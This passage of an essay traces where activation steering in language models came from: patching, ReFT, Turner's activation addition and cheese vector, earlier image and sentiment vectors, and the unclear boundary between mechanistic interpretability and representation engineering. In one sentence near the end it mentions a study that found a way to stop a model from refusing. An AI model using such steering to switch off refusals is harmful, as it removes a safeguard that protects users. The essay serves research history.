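One group did get from swapping activations to steering. Its first step was to use swaps to train networks as well as test them. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), which Geiger co-wrote, proposed training a network to respond to interchange interventions as a chosen algorithm would.

Another step was to swap only part of an activation. Swapping all of it changes everything that the location represents. In 2023, Geiger, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search, which learns which directions to swap. Bereska and Gavves treat the underlying operation as a form of patching restricted to a subspace. For a single direction r of length 1, the swap is

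h(new) = h_B + (r · h_A − r · h_B) r

The search adjusts r until these swaps change the network's output as the algorithm predicts. For example, let the politeness direction be r = (0.6, 0.8), with h_A = (3, 6) and h_B = (2, 1). Replacing h_B's component along r with h_A's gives (4.76, 4.68), which has the same politeness score as h_A, 6.6. Formality, which lies along (0.8, −0.6), stays at 1.0, whereas patching the whole activation would change it to −1.2.

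The formula still needs a second input to supply the score r · h_A. If the researcher picks a target score t instead, the formula becomes

h(new) = h + (t − r · h) r

With t = 7, this turns (2, 1) into (5, 5), the same result as adding the steering vector (3, 4) in the first toy case. The swap is then a form of steering whose strength depends on how far the input is from the target.

Representation finetuning, which Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses several directions and learns the targets as well:

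h(new) = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The rows of R are the directions, and Wh + b gives the target score along each. Training adjusts R, W and b to make the desired outputs more likely, while the model's own weights stay fixed. ReFT-r1, the steering method that came closest to fine-tuning in the original AxBench comparison, is named after this work. Wu was a lead author of both papers.

This route starts with Pearl's account of causation, formal theories of abstraction and experiments on sentence reasoning. None of its main steps requires the Circuits thread. But by 2023 Geiger and colleagues were citing Olah's and Elhage's papers and offering causal abstraction as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, so later work may have drawn on both traditions. Representation finetuning came a year after activation addition, so it is limited evidence of what would have happened by 2023 without circuits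 research.

### What patching adds to the case for shared credit

Activation patching did not come from circuits research, so premise 2 of the argument for shared credit is false for patching. Circuits researchers did develop path patching and causal scrubbing, but steering uses neither. Path patching traces effects through particular components, and causal scrubbing tests detailed explanations of how a model works. Someone can add a politeness vector without such an explanation.

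Premise 1 is also weak, because steering requires recording activations and changing them during a run, but not swapping them between inputs. Patching can help a researcher decide where to steer, but so can trying each layer and measuring the results.

Premise 3 is better supported. Some of the researchers who developed activation addition had earlier used resampling, a form of patching, to study a maze-solving network. That experience could have encouraged them to treat activations as something to change as well as read. If so, circuits research would deserve credit for passing on a method that others invented.

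The best evidence against premise 4 is a 2018 study that predates both the Circuits thread and the work of Vig and colleagues. Mario Giulianelli and colleagues trained probes to read the grammatical number of a sentence's subject from a recurrent language model. They then used the probes to adjust the model's activations as it ran, which made it better at matching verbs to their subjects. Geiger and colleagues' 2023 paper places this study among the earliest attempts to control a network by intervening on its activations. The adjustment differed for each input, so it was not a reusable steering vector. But by 2018 language researchers were reading a property from a model's activations and changing those activations to improve its output.

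## Activation addition

Most steering research changes a model by adding a vector to its activations. The argument for shared credit would therefore be helped more if this operation came from circuits research than if patching or superposition did. A team led by Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, named the operation "activation addition". In 2023 the team tested it on a small network that solves mazes and then on GPT-2 XL, the model in which Meng and colleagues had traced facts.

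### "Love" minus "Hate"

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, set out the method as a short algorithm. The user chooses two contrasting prompts, a layer, a coefficient c and the position at which to start adding. The program pads the shorter contrast prompt with spaces, runs the model on both prompts and records the activations that enter the chosen layer. It then subtracts one set from the other, position by position. When the model reaches the same layer on the user's own prompt, the program adds c times the difference and lets the run continue. At each position t that the contrast prompts cover,

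h(new, t) = h(t) + c × (h₊(t) − h₋(t))

In the team's main example, the model continues the prompt "I hate you because". The contrast prompts are "Love" and "Hate", the layer is 6 of 48, counting from 0, and the coefficient is 5. GPT-2 treats "Love" as one token but splits "Hate" into "H" and "ate", so the program adds a space after "Love" to make the lengths match.

| Position | User's prompt | Positive prompt | Negative prompt | Added |
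|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start marker | start marker | start marker | 0 |
| 1 | "I" | "Love" | "H" | 5 × (Love − H) |
| 2 | "hate" | space | "ate" | 5 × (space − ate) |
| 3 | "you" | – | – | nothing |
| 4 | "because" | – | – | nothing |

Each name in the last column stands for an activation of 1,600 numbers. Position 0 stays the same because all three prompts start with the same marker, and a GPT-2 token can receive information only from earlier tokens. The activation for "ate" contains information about the whole word "Hate" because "H" comes before it. The model predicts the next word at "because", a position the method doesn't alter, so the change can affect the output only through attention heads that attend to the altered positions.

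The "love vector" is therefore two vectors, and neither is a clean contrast between love and hate. Steering still worked, and where the ordinary model continued the prompt with "you're a coward", the steered model wrote "you're a wonderful person". The team picked each example from three completions, except the more striking one that opens its forum post, which it picked from 30.

The subtraction turned out to matter. When the team added "Love" at the same layer and subtracted nothing, the completions were not loving. One likely reason is that all of a model's activations share a large constant part m, which has nothing to do with love. If the activations for the two prompts are m + p and m + q, adding five times the first alone adds 5m as well as 5p, whereas the subtraction removes m:

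5(m + p) − 5(m + q) = 5(p − q)

Subtracting the activations for a space character also removes m, and the team found that even this helped, but not always enough. For example, the model wrote "you're a jerk" when the team added "Love" minus a space at a later layer and a lower strength.

The added vectors were often very large. With the prompts "Anger" and "Calm" and a coefficient of 10, the added vector was nearly ten times as long as the activation it changed. GPT-2 can still work with such large additions partly because it rescales each activation to a standard length before a layer processes it. In the first toy case, adding 10 times (3, 4) to (2, 1) gives (32, 41), which points along (0.62, 0.79). Adding 2,000 times the vector gives a direction of (0.60, 0.80), so the next layer would receive almost the same input. The team got coherent text from "Anger" minus "Calm" at a coefficient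 of 2,000. But a coefficient of 100 on one of its wedding vectors produced nonsense, and the team could not explain the difference.

### Tests on weddings and other topics

The most careful test used a vector made by subtracting the model's activations for a space from its activations for "weddings". If the vector works as intended, adding it should make the model better at predicting text about weddings and no worse at predicting other text. Turner and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a text lower probability, and divided the steered model's perplexity by the ordinary model's. They did the same after placing the word "weddings" in front of each sentence.

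| Sentences | Vector | Extra word |
|---|---|---|
| About weddings | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| About other things | 0.994 | 1.132 |

A ratio below 1 is an improvement. The vector and the word helped about equally on text about weddings, but the word made other text harder to predict, which shows that the vector has a different effect from an extra word. It doesn't show that steering is better than prompting, because nobody would prompt a model with just one word. In Wu and colleagues' later benchmark, proper instructions did much better than any steering vector.

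Another experiment supports that conclusion. The team took the embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm", the vectors that represent the words before any layer has processed them, and added their difference at layer 20. This made the text little or no angrier. The normal steering vector, recorded at layer 20, did make it angrier, so the first 20 layers must have computed something that the steering depends on.

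When the team added the wedding vector at layer 6, over 90% of completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without it. For other topics, the increase was only 5% to 20%, and the vector for "art" did not work. A later version of the paper tested newer models. On Meta's Llama 3, steering lowered a standard toxicity score from 0.114 to 0.108. With steering, the model also continued 67% of negative film reviews in a positive tone, up from 42%, but the text became less fluent.

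Turner and colleagues reported several failures. They spent an hour trying to find a vector that made the model speak French and did not succeed, although a reader later made one from sentences that start in English and finish in French. "Anger" minus "Calm" worked, but the same words in lower case had little effect. The team also tried to give the model a rule, using a prompt about following the word "goose" with a scream, but got garbled text about dying. A single vector could change the topic or tone, but this one did not make the model's behavior depend on a condition.

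### Attribute vectors in image models

Researchers working on image generators had used almost the same method for years. These networks turn a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. In 2015, Anders Larsen and colleagues averaged the latent vectors of pictures with a visual attribute, subtracted the average for pictures without it, and added the result to the latent vector of a new picture. Tom White made a "smile vector" this way in 2016.

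White also noticed a problem that steering vectors still have. Suppose 70% of the smiling photographs show women, but only 40% of the others do. The difference in means is then

(smiling − not smiling) + 0.3 × (woman − man)

and adding it makes a man smile and look less masculine at the same time. White's remedy was to balance men and women in both sets. Turner took the example as a sign that steering could be precise if the contrasting prompts differ only in the intended property.

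Also in 2016, Paul Upchurch and colleagues added a difference in means to hidden-layer activations instead of latent vectors. They altered the activations that a trained image-recognition network produced for a photograph, then searched for a new photograph that would produce the altered activations. Steering a language model requires no such search because the model's remaining layers turn the altered activations into text.

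### Steering language models before 2023

In 2019, shortly before the Circuits thread began, Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues introduced Plug and Play Language Models, a method that controls a language model's writing by changing its activations. A separate classifier scores the text for a property such as positive sentiment. Before each new word, the method calculates a small change to the activations that would raise the score, and applies it. The method produces no vector that anyone could save and reuse, and the repeated calculations make it slow.

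Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, supplied reusable vectors and the term "steering vector". They asked whether adding one vector z could make the smallest GPT-2 produce a chosen sentence word for word. They started with a random z and adjusted it by gradient descent to maximise

Σ log P(next word | earlier words, z)

while the model's weights stayed fixed. They compared the model's output with the target sentence on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means a perfect match. Adding z in the middle layers scored 100, adding it to the embeddings scored 34, and adding it just before the output scored 7.

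A repeat of the experiment, using sentences with their words shuffled and random tokens, tested whether the 768-number vectors were simply compressed copies of the sentences. Shuffled sentences were harder to recover than real ones, and random tokens were harder still, so the vectors must rely partly on what the model has learned about language.

They then used the vectors to change a sentence's sentiment. They found z for 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant reviews, subtracted one average from the other, and added the result to the vector for a new review:

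z(new) = z + λ × (average positive z − average negative z)

At λ = 1.5, the method changed "the desserts were very bland" to "the desserts were very tasty". In the other direction, λ = 1.5 turned "the taste is excellent!" into repetitive text about bitterness, and λ = 2 produced "the taste is unpleasant". The method performed about as well as models that other researchers had built for this task, and it stayed competitive with only ten examples of each kind.

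A year before Turner's post, Subramani and colleagues published a method that steers a language model with a difference in means. The method still had to optimise a separate z for each review before changing its sentiment, and that step remained to be removed. Subramani and colleagues built on Dathathri's work and on earlier networks that compress and rewrite sentences. They cited no circuits research in the main text of their paper.

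### The cheese vector

Turner's project began with a network that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When Langosco's team placed it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Turner wanted to know what goals the network had learned. He announced the project as "shard theory mechanistic interpretability", after his theory that training gives an agent many separate goals, each active in different situations.

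Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, describe the method that became activation addition. With the mouse at the start of a maze, they recorded 32,768 activations about halfway through the network, once with the cheese present and once without it. The difference is the cheese vector:

c = A(cheese, start) − A(no cheese, start)

They then subtracted c at every step the mouse took. In the version the team published in March 2023, the typical probability of turning towards the cheese at a fork fell from 0.81 to 0.03 across 100 mazes. Random vectors of similar size just made the mouse's behaviour incoherent.

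At the starting square, this is exactly activation patching, because

A(cheese, start) − c = A(no cheese, start)

so the subtraction replaces one run's activations with another's. Once the mouse moves, the terms no longer cancel, and c becomes a fixed steering vector that the team applies to new inputs. The cheese vector is therefore a real case in which patching and steering meet, as well as an algebraic one.

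Adding the vector had almost no effect, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was in nearly the same place. Peli Grietzer, one of the lead authors, suggested that subtracting the vector stops the network from detecting cheese at that spot. This explains both results better than the idea that the vector represents a general desire for cheese.

The vector also helped the team find the parts of the network that track the cheese. Grietzer looked through the channels (groups of activations) that the vector affected, and the team eventually identified 11 out of 128 whose activity followed the cheese around the maze. Setting one activation in one of these channels to 5.5 often sent the mouse to the matching place. To check what the channels represent, the team replaced their activations with those from another maze, as in causal scrubbing. This changed the mouse's preferred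 move at a fork in 40% of mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

In January 2023, after the technique had worked in a few mazes, Turner put the chance at 60% that it would let people change a language model's values quickly and without training. He lowered this to 35% in early March, when similar vectors failed in the maze network, and raised it to 65% five days later, partly because he had learned of related work. The forum post *Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector* presented the GPT-2 results in May.

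### Truthful answers and averaged pairs

The next month, Kenneth Li and colleagues published inference-time intervention. They trained a probe on each attention head to tell true statements from false ones, and used the probes to choose which heads to change. They then shifted the output of those heads at every token towards the activations associated with true statements. Turner and colleagues say that Li's team developed the method independently. Activation addition can work with two prompts. Inference-time intervention needs dozens of examples, but it also provides a way to choose where in the model to intervene.

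In December 2023, Nina Rimsky and colleagues, including Turner, introduced contrastive activation addition and tested it on Meta's Llama 2 chat models. They wrote many multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as flattery and paired each question with two opposite answers. They recorded the activations at the answer letter, averaged the differences over all the pairs, and added this average to the activations at every token after the user's prompt. Averaging reduces the effect of accidental differences, such as the stray "H" in "Hate", because they vary from pair to pair. The result is a difference in means, as in the first toy case. Turner's team had not tried averaging in May, although White had used it for smiles seven years earlier.

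### What Turner's team took from circuits research

Tool use is the easiest kind of dependence to confirm. The software Turner and colleagues list includes TransformerLens, a library Nanda created for mechanistic interpretability of language models. It lets a researcher record and change activations in a few lines of code. TransformerLens probably saved the team time, but the experiment didn't depend on it heavily. The maze team had written its own code for the same purpose, and a reader of the forum post got the "Love" vector working on another company's model within weeks.

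The team also used concepts from circuits research. It described GPT-2 in terms of the residual stream and cited Elhage and colleagues' 2021 paper for the point that the difference between two embeddings is one component of a steering vector. That observation led to the test at layer 20. Circuits research therefore helped the team understand its method, though the team did not need it to invent the method.

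Theory seems to have come later as well. The published paper presents the linear representation hypothesis as its own hypothesis, "following" Elhage and colleagues' work on superposition. But in the forum post, the team treated linear directions as something its results supported. It called the existing explanations vague and wrote that it was surprised the technique worked at all, which would be unlikely if it had deduced the method from a theory of features. The March post on mazes is even clearer about the team's approach: "Who cares about a lit review or some fancy theory".

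Patching is more likely to have influenced the idea. The March post originally called all of its edits "patches". Turner replaced the word in April because many of the edits added or subtracted vectors instead of copying activations from another run. The original wording suggests that he was already thinking about activations in terms of patching. But the resampling experiments can't have been the source, because the cheese vector was the first edit the team tried, and it led them to the channels they later resampled.

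The strongest evidence of a direct debt concerns *Understanding RL Vision*, a 2020 Distill article that Jacob Hilton wrote with Olah and three others who had co-written the first Circuits article. Hilton's team studied a network that plays a simple video game and made small edits that stopped it from noticing objects such as buzzsaws, which is very similar to stopping a mouse from noticing cheese. Turner knew of this work early on, because in his first list of predictions he gave a 70% chance that his method would do at least as well as "the fancier buzzsaw edit". His subtraction was simpler than the edits Hilton's team had found by optimisation, but circuits researchers had already pursued the goal of blinding an agent to one object.

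Turner named a different inspiration for the vector itself, which was work on a "truth vector" in language models. The most likely candidate is Collin Burns and colleagues' 2022 paper on finding directions for truth without labels, which Mini and colleagues cite. That paper is probing research, not circuits research.

Nanda's Othello result, which the forum post discusses as a similar case of steering, can't have been the inspiration, because he published it at the end of March 2023, about two months after the first cheese vector. His personal influence is harder to rule out. He gave feedback on the original proposal for the maze project, and both he and Olah commented on a draft about GPT-2. Lawrence Chan and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who co-wrote the work on causal scrubbing, also helped the maze team. Turner's group worked among people who regarded examining a network's internals and changing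 its activations as normal.

### The argument over priority

The post about GPT-2 appeared on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, and got an enthusiastic reception. Thomas Kwa called it "the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment I've seen", though he later revised that ranking. Dan Hendrycks, posting as "Dan H", was less impressed and asked for a more thorough account of related work, especially a comparison with task arithmetic, which Gabriel Ilharco, Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues had published in December 2022.

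Task arithmetic subtracts a model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterwards, and adds a multiple of the difference to the original weights:

θ(new) = θ + λ(θ(fine-tuned) − θ)

This looks like activation addition with weights in place of activations. Hendrycks had found only one sentence about it, in a footnote. He had also misread the post's formatting and thought the related work section covered just two papers, when by Turner's count it covered 14. Oliver Habryka, a forum moderator, replied that the comparison was about as detailed as those in Hendrycks's own papers.

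Turner answered that the two methods were very different. Task arithmetic needs a fine-tuned model, while his method needs only a few runs of the original model. He moved the comparison out of the footnote and expanded it.

Another researcher at first could not tell whether the two methods were basically the same, but then sided with Hendrycks. This researcher regarded activation vectors in image models as the closest precedent and also listed patching and edits along probe directions. The post had presented activation additions as a new way of interacting with language models, but the researcher thought the team had "adapted some well-explored ideas" to a use it cared about. The researcher considered the choice between weights and activations, or between averaging and training, a minor variation. Turner thanked the researcher and said the comment would improve the coming paper.

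The critic's claim about weights and activations is partly right. Many layers add a fixed vector b, called a bias, to their output, and b is one of the model's weights. Adding αv to the activations at every token has the same effect as changing b to b + αv. Mini and colleagues describe the cheese vector as a custom bias. The equivalence doesn't hold for the GPT-2 method, which changes the activations at only the first few tokens, and task arithmetic changes far more than a bias.

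The critic also wrote that averaging is more or less one step of gradient descent. In a simple case this is exactly true. Suppose a linear probe w starts at zero and learns by logistic regression from equal numbers of positive and negative examples. With a learning rate of η, its first step gives

w = (η/4) × (average positive activation − average negative activation)

which is the difference in means on a different scale. But training normally continues, and the probe then moves towards whatever direction classifies best. The two methods start in the same place, yet the difference in means steered much better than the fully trained probe in AxBench.

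Comparing the earlier work on three points shows what was new.

| Work | Language model | Vector found without optimisation | Vector works on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image attribute vectors, 2015–16 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Plug and Play, 2019 | Yes | No | No |
| Subramani and colleagues, 2022 | Yes | No | Yes, for sentiment |
| Cheese vector, early 2023 | No | Yes | If the cheese is in a similar place |
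| GPT-2 XL, May 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Turner's team combined elements that already existed. The combination was useful because people could now try an idea for a vector in minutes. Turner wrote in his post that others had already steered language models by adding vectors, and claimed only that his team was the first to do so without optimisation.

Five months after the argument, Hendrycks co-authored the paper on representation engineering, which drew the same complaint about neglecting earlier work. His comments prove that at least one member of that team knew about activation addition by May 2023. But he had been arguing that the idea of steering was not new, so his comments don't prove that the team got it from Turner.

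In 2024, Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its chatbot with an amplified feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Turner responded that his own papers on mazes and GPT-2 were "under-cited/-credited" and asked people to cite them. His complaint is compatible with what his critics had said, since a team can adapt an old technique, make it popular, and then go uncredited when others use it. By the same standard, Subramani and colleagues have at least as good a complaint, because they steered a language model a year before Turner did and Zou and colleagues left them out of their related work section.

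### Testing the premises

Premise 1 is strongest here. Much of steering research consists of adding vectors to activations, though some methods steer by other means, such as LoRRA's extra matrices.

Premise 2 is false for the operation itself. Larsen and White added attribute vectors in image models, and Dathathri and Subramani changed the activations of language models. None of them took the method from circuits research. The people are harder to separate than the papers, because Gabriel Goh, who co-wrote the first Circuits article, had used directions in latent space to control generated images and text in 2017. Turner's post also cites that work as a precursor. But Goh did it three years before circuits research began, so it counts as earlier representation research by someone who later became a circuits researcher.

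Premise 3 is partly true. Turner's team took software, vocabulary and advice from circuits researchers, and Hilton's article probably helped suggest the cheese experiment. Zou and colleagues' references show less influence from circuits research on representation engineering. Circuits researchers therefore deserve some credit for the maze and GPT-2 studies, and for later work to the extent that it depended on those studies.

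For premise 4, the independent discoveries matter most. Li's team reached a similar method within a month of Turner's post, but their work is not a clean test because Li had worked on Othello and his co-author Wattenberg had worked on superposition with Anthropic. Also in 2023, Jack Merullo and colleagues found that a vector which one layer of a language model uses to turn "Poland" into "Warsaw" will turn "China" into "Beijing" when added in an unrelated context. They were studying the model's mechanisms, so a defender of circuits research could credit it for their result too. It is much harder to credit circuits research for the work of Subramani and colleagues. By 2022 they had a fixed sentiment vector, a language model that responded to it, and a difference in means. The only remaining step was to try the subtraction on ordinary activations, which was the first thing Turner tried in the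 maze.

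## Where the boundary between the two lines is drawn

Turner announced the maze project as mechanistic interpretability, and it led to activation addition. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) includes the same project in its survey of representation engineering. Crediting such work to one field or the other requires a rule for sorting papers. The obvious criteria are what a paper studies, where its inquiry starts, what it is for and who wrote it.

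### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuits research from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image network's output. Saphra and Wiegreffe explain that saliency methods dominated interpretability research on images at the time, although many researchers had begun to doubt their results. Language researchers were already using probes and studying individual neurons, but machine learning still centered on computer vision. At ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, over three times as many papers referred to the main computer vision conference as to any of the main language conferences. The term marked a real difference within computer vision. Olah did not coin it to separate circuits research from steering, and it became less informative when circuits researchers turned to language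 models in 2021.

Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings of "mechanistic" in current use. In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic research discovers causal mechanisms inside a network that explain at least part of how it turns input into output. The broad technical sense covers any research on a network's internals. In the narrow cultural sense, the term means work by the mechanistic interpretability community, many of whose members took up the subject because they feared that AI could threaten human survival. The broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research on AI, especially on language models.

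The next table shows how these meanings apply to three kinds of work. The first is a hypothetical study in which language researchers train a probe but never intervene on the model.

| Sense | Probe study | Vig and colleagues on gender bias | Zou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | No | Yes | Partly |
| Broad technical | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | No | No | Disputed |
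| Broad cultural | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Zou and colleagues' work only partly meets the narrow technical definition, because they show that a direction affects the output but don't trace how the network produces or uses that direction. The two broad senses don't distinguish circuits research from steering, since they cover both.

### A stricter definition

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define mechanistic interpretability by four conditions on its explanations. An explanation must concern the neural network itself, rather than a larger product that adds tools or special prompts, and it must refer to things that exist in the network. It must be causal and mechanistic, which means it goes step by step from cause to effect without unexplained gaps. It must also be falsifiable, so that evidence could show it to be wrong.

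One of their examples is the statement that a cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms. Tungsten is real, but the statement doesn't explain how the atoms make the cube heavy. A typical steering result has the same gap. "The model wrote politely because we added the politeness vector" gives a real cause but doesn't explain how the later layers turned that vector into polite words.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want the steps of an explanation to match the model's own. Suppose a network receives the numbers 2 and 3 and outputs 25. One explanation is that it adds them to get 5 and squares the result. But the network could compute 4, 12 and 9 and add those, because (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b². The first explanation would then predict every output correctly but describe the wrong algorithm. A researcher could detect the mistake by looking for the 5 among the activations.

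This definition excludes concept-based interpretability, which looks for human concepts in a network, as Kim and colleagues did with stripes. It also excludes most steering research for the same reason. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that the excluded work could still supply material for mechanistic explanations.

Much of circuits research fails too. One of its best-known findings concerns induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue the sequence "ABABA" with "B" by attending to what followed "A" earlier. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that a complete account would also have to explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it uses the heads' output to make a prediction. By that standard, most early mechanistic work would not count. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that a 2023 paper by Vikrant Varma and colleagues on the "efficiency" of competing circuits may fail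 the condition about real things, because it relies on a hypothetical measure. But they accept an account of how a small network performs modular arithmetic, the kind people use to add hours on a clock.

The definition is clear enough that two people applying it to an explanation will usually agree. However, it splits circuits research and puts many circuits papers on the same side as steering.

### What a paper studies and where it starts

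Zou and colleagues drew the boundary by unit of analysis, with neurons and their connections on one side and populations of neurons on the other. But the features in circuits research are directions that can span many neurons, and circuits researchers now build circuits out of SAE features. Wehner and colleagues' survey of representation engineering also includes a study that protects private data by suppressing individual neurons. Sorting by unit would therefore assign a good deal of work to a field whose members don't claim it.

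The contrast between "bottom-up" and "top-down" research is no more dependable. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) states that all mechanistic methods share a "top-down approach", the label Zou and colleagues chose for the alternative to mechanistic interpretability. Yet its introduction describes mechanistic researchers as starting from neurons and circuits and building upward.

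Both descriptions fit some of the research. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 chooses between "Mary" and "John" by starting with that behaviour and working backwards from the output, which is a top-down approach. Someone who steers with an SAE starts at the bottom by extracting thousands of unlabelled features, then looks for one that matches a concept. A single study can also change direction. Turner's team went from the mouse's behaviour to the cheese vector, and from there to the channels that track the cheese.

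### How surveys classify the disputed methods

Surveys must choose which papers to include, so comparing them is a useful test of whether specialists agree on the boundary. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers mechanistic interpretability, and the other two surveys in this table cover representation engineering.

| Survey | Activation patching | SAEs | Steering vectors |
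|---|---|---|---|
| Wehner and colleagues | Excluded | Included | Included |
| *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* | Included | Included | Included |
| Zhang and colleagues | Included | Included | Included |

Researchers in both fields claim SAEs and steering vectors as their own, and the two surveys of representation engineering disagree about patching. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* places patching where the two fields meet and suggests that it could count as a very fine-grained form of representation engineering. The survey is also inconsistent about SAEs, since its classification of representation engineering methods includes techniques that use them, but a later chapter compares SAEs with representation engineering as if the two were alternatives.

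Wehner and colleagues exclude patching from representation engineering because patching replaces activations completely, while representation engineering modifies the existing ones. But a replacement can also be written as an addition, as the algebra of patching showed, so this distinction depends on notation. Their other, better reason is that researchers who patch usually want to understand what causes a behaviour, whereas representation engineers care more about steering it usefully.

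### Explanation and control

That second reason is about the researcher's aim. Wehner and colleagues define representation engineering as manipulating a model's representations to control its behaviour with regard to a concept. Braun similarly describes it as inspired by interpretability and focused on control.

Zhang and colleagues list patching twice, once among the methods for locating the causes of a behaviour and once among the methods for steering. They say the operation is identical in both cases and only the objective differs. For example, a researcher might set an attention head's output to zero to find out whether the head contributes to biased answers. A company might keep the same head at zero in its product to make the answers less biased. Both could use the same code, the researcher to explain the model and the company to control it.

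The aim of a single experiment like this usually makes clear which line it belongs to, but this test works less well for whole papers. Zou and colleagues devoted half of their programme to reading concepts, which changes nothing in the model. Wehner and colleagues count the Othello study by Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg as an application of representation engineering, although that team steered the model mainly to check an explanation of how it represents the board. The study of refusal that Nanda supervised gives both a partial explanation of how a model refuses and a way to stop it from refusing. Zhang and colleagues use the term "mechanistic interpretability" just as broadly. Their survey includes methods for reducing the computation models need by skipping layers, which are meant neither to explain a behaviour nor to steer it.

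Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a reason to expect such mixtures. They argue that how precise an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Someone who needs guarantees about a safety-critical system needs a very precise explanation, while a rougher one may be enough for monitoring or steering a model. On this view, someone who steers a model also relies on an explanation, though often a crude one.

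### The authors' community

Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers by their lead authors when they use "mechanistic" in its narrow cultural sense. They count a paper as mechanistic if its lead authors entered the field through the mechanistic interpretability community or the AI alignment community associated with it. They place a paper in the older tradition if its lead authors have close ties to the language researchers who were already studying interpretability. Jacob Andreas, a language researcher, suspected that the distinction was mainly about authors' social networks.

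The rule classifies representation engineering oddly. Saphra and Wiegreffe use Belinkov's complaint about Zou and colleagues' paper to illustrate friction between language researchers and the mechanistic community, even though Zou and colleagues present their approach as the alternative to mechanistic interpretability. The classification makes sense if the community includes alignment researchers in general, since Hendrycks and his co-authors work on AI safety. But "mechanistic" then refers to the researchers' background, so it can't also describe the method they were arguing against.

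Nanda's 2022 guide had a similar difficulty. It counted activation patching as mechanistic but not the paper by Meng and colleagues that it credited with the technique. Nanda avoided a strict technical definition and said that mechanistic work "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste, which gives readers little help in predicting how the guide would class another paper. A rule based on aims could justify leaving the paper out, since Meng and colleagues used patching as a step towards editing facts, but the guide didn't rely on such a rule.

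Communities also change. Mechanistic researchers were fairly easy to identify while they still published mainly on blogs and forums, but many language researchers have since adopted the "mechanistic" label. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this partly to incentives, including grants and students who ask for the subject by name. Belinkov, who co-founded the main workshop on interpreting language models, later co-wrote the paper defending SAEs as steering tools. Classified by community, that paper belongs at least partly to the older tradition, although its main tool came to language models through circuits research. Sorting work by community therefore gives fairly stable results for the period before 2023 and increasingly arbitrary ones afterwards.

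### The case for a real boundary

There may be a boundary even though people disagree over hard cases. Nobody would call the study of InceptionV1's curve detectors steering research, or the wedding vector a circuit. A defender of the distinction can point to three differences between such clear cases.

The two lines have different aims and standards of success. AxBench scored steering methods on the text they produced, regardless of why a vector worked. Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by how well it accounted for the model's choice of name. Success by one standard doesn't guarantee success by the other. Braun's different vectors for the same behaviour performed about equally well, so their performance could not show which, if any, matched the model's own representation. And a correct explanation might reveal that a behaviour has many backup components, which would make the behaviour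 harder to control.

The two lines also differ in which methods they expect to work on large models. According to Wehner and colleagues, representation engineers think circuits can explain simple mechanisms but are less able to explain higher-level concepts. The growth in the number of tests with model size gives this view some support. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024, so patching each head separately takes about seven times as many runs in the larger model. Testing every pair of heads for interactions takes 10,296 tests in GPT-2 small and 523,776 in the larger model. Computing a difference in means from 50 pairs of prompts takes 100 runs in either model, although each run takes more compute in the larger one.

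*Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* reports that representation engineering works better on larger models, possibly because they form clearer linear representations. If that pattern continued while circuits became impossible to follow, it would be good evidence that the two lines of research are separate and have different prospects. The evidence is still thin because, as the survey also notes, most of the experiments used models with fewer than ten billion parameters.

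Circuits researchers can reply that they don't have to test every component by hand. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe ACDC, a method that automates the search for circuits, though it still needs many separate interventions. Researchers can also use gradients to estimate the effect of each patch and then run only the most promising patches. Ayonrinde and Jaburi raise the deeper problem that even correct low-level explanations may not add up to a useful high-level one. They compare this to the uncertainty over whether physicists can derive the laws of thermodynamics from the laws of particles.

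### The case against it

The use of gradients is also one of the best arguments against the boundary. The earlier table of four prompts used the gradient to estimate the effect of adding a steering vector. Replacing that vector with the difference between the activations on two prompts makes the same calculation a rough estimate of the effect of patching. A researcher looking for important components and one looking for a good steering vector can therefore calculate the same quantity. Saphra and Wiegreffe also note that mechanistic researchers gave up the original purpose of their name when they adopted gradient methods, since Olah had wanted to distinguish circuits research from saliency methods, which were mostly based on gradients.

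Steering researchers concede much of this. Wehner and colleagues say that representation engineering partly grew out of mechanistic interpretability. They repeat the contrast between bottom-up and top-down approaches, but write that in practice there is "no clear delineation" between the two fields. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* reaches nearly the same conclusion and adds that the two have the same goal.

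That last claim goes too far if the goal is to control a model, because an explanation can be valuable even if nobody uses it to change anything. Explaining does differ from controlling, but the difference is more useful for classifying experiments and claims than papers, methods or people.

### What the boundary does to the argument

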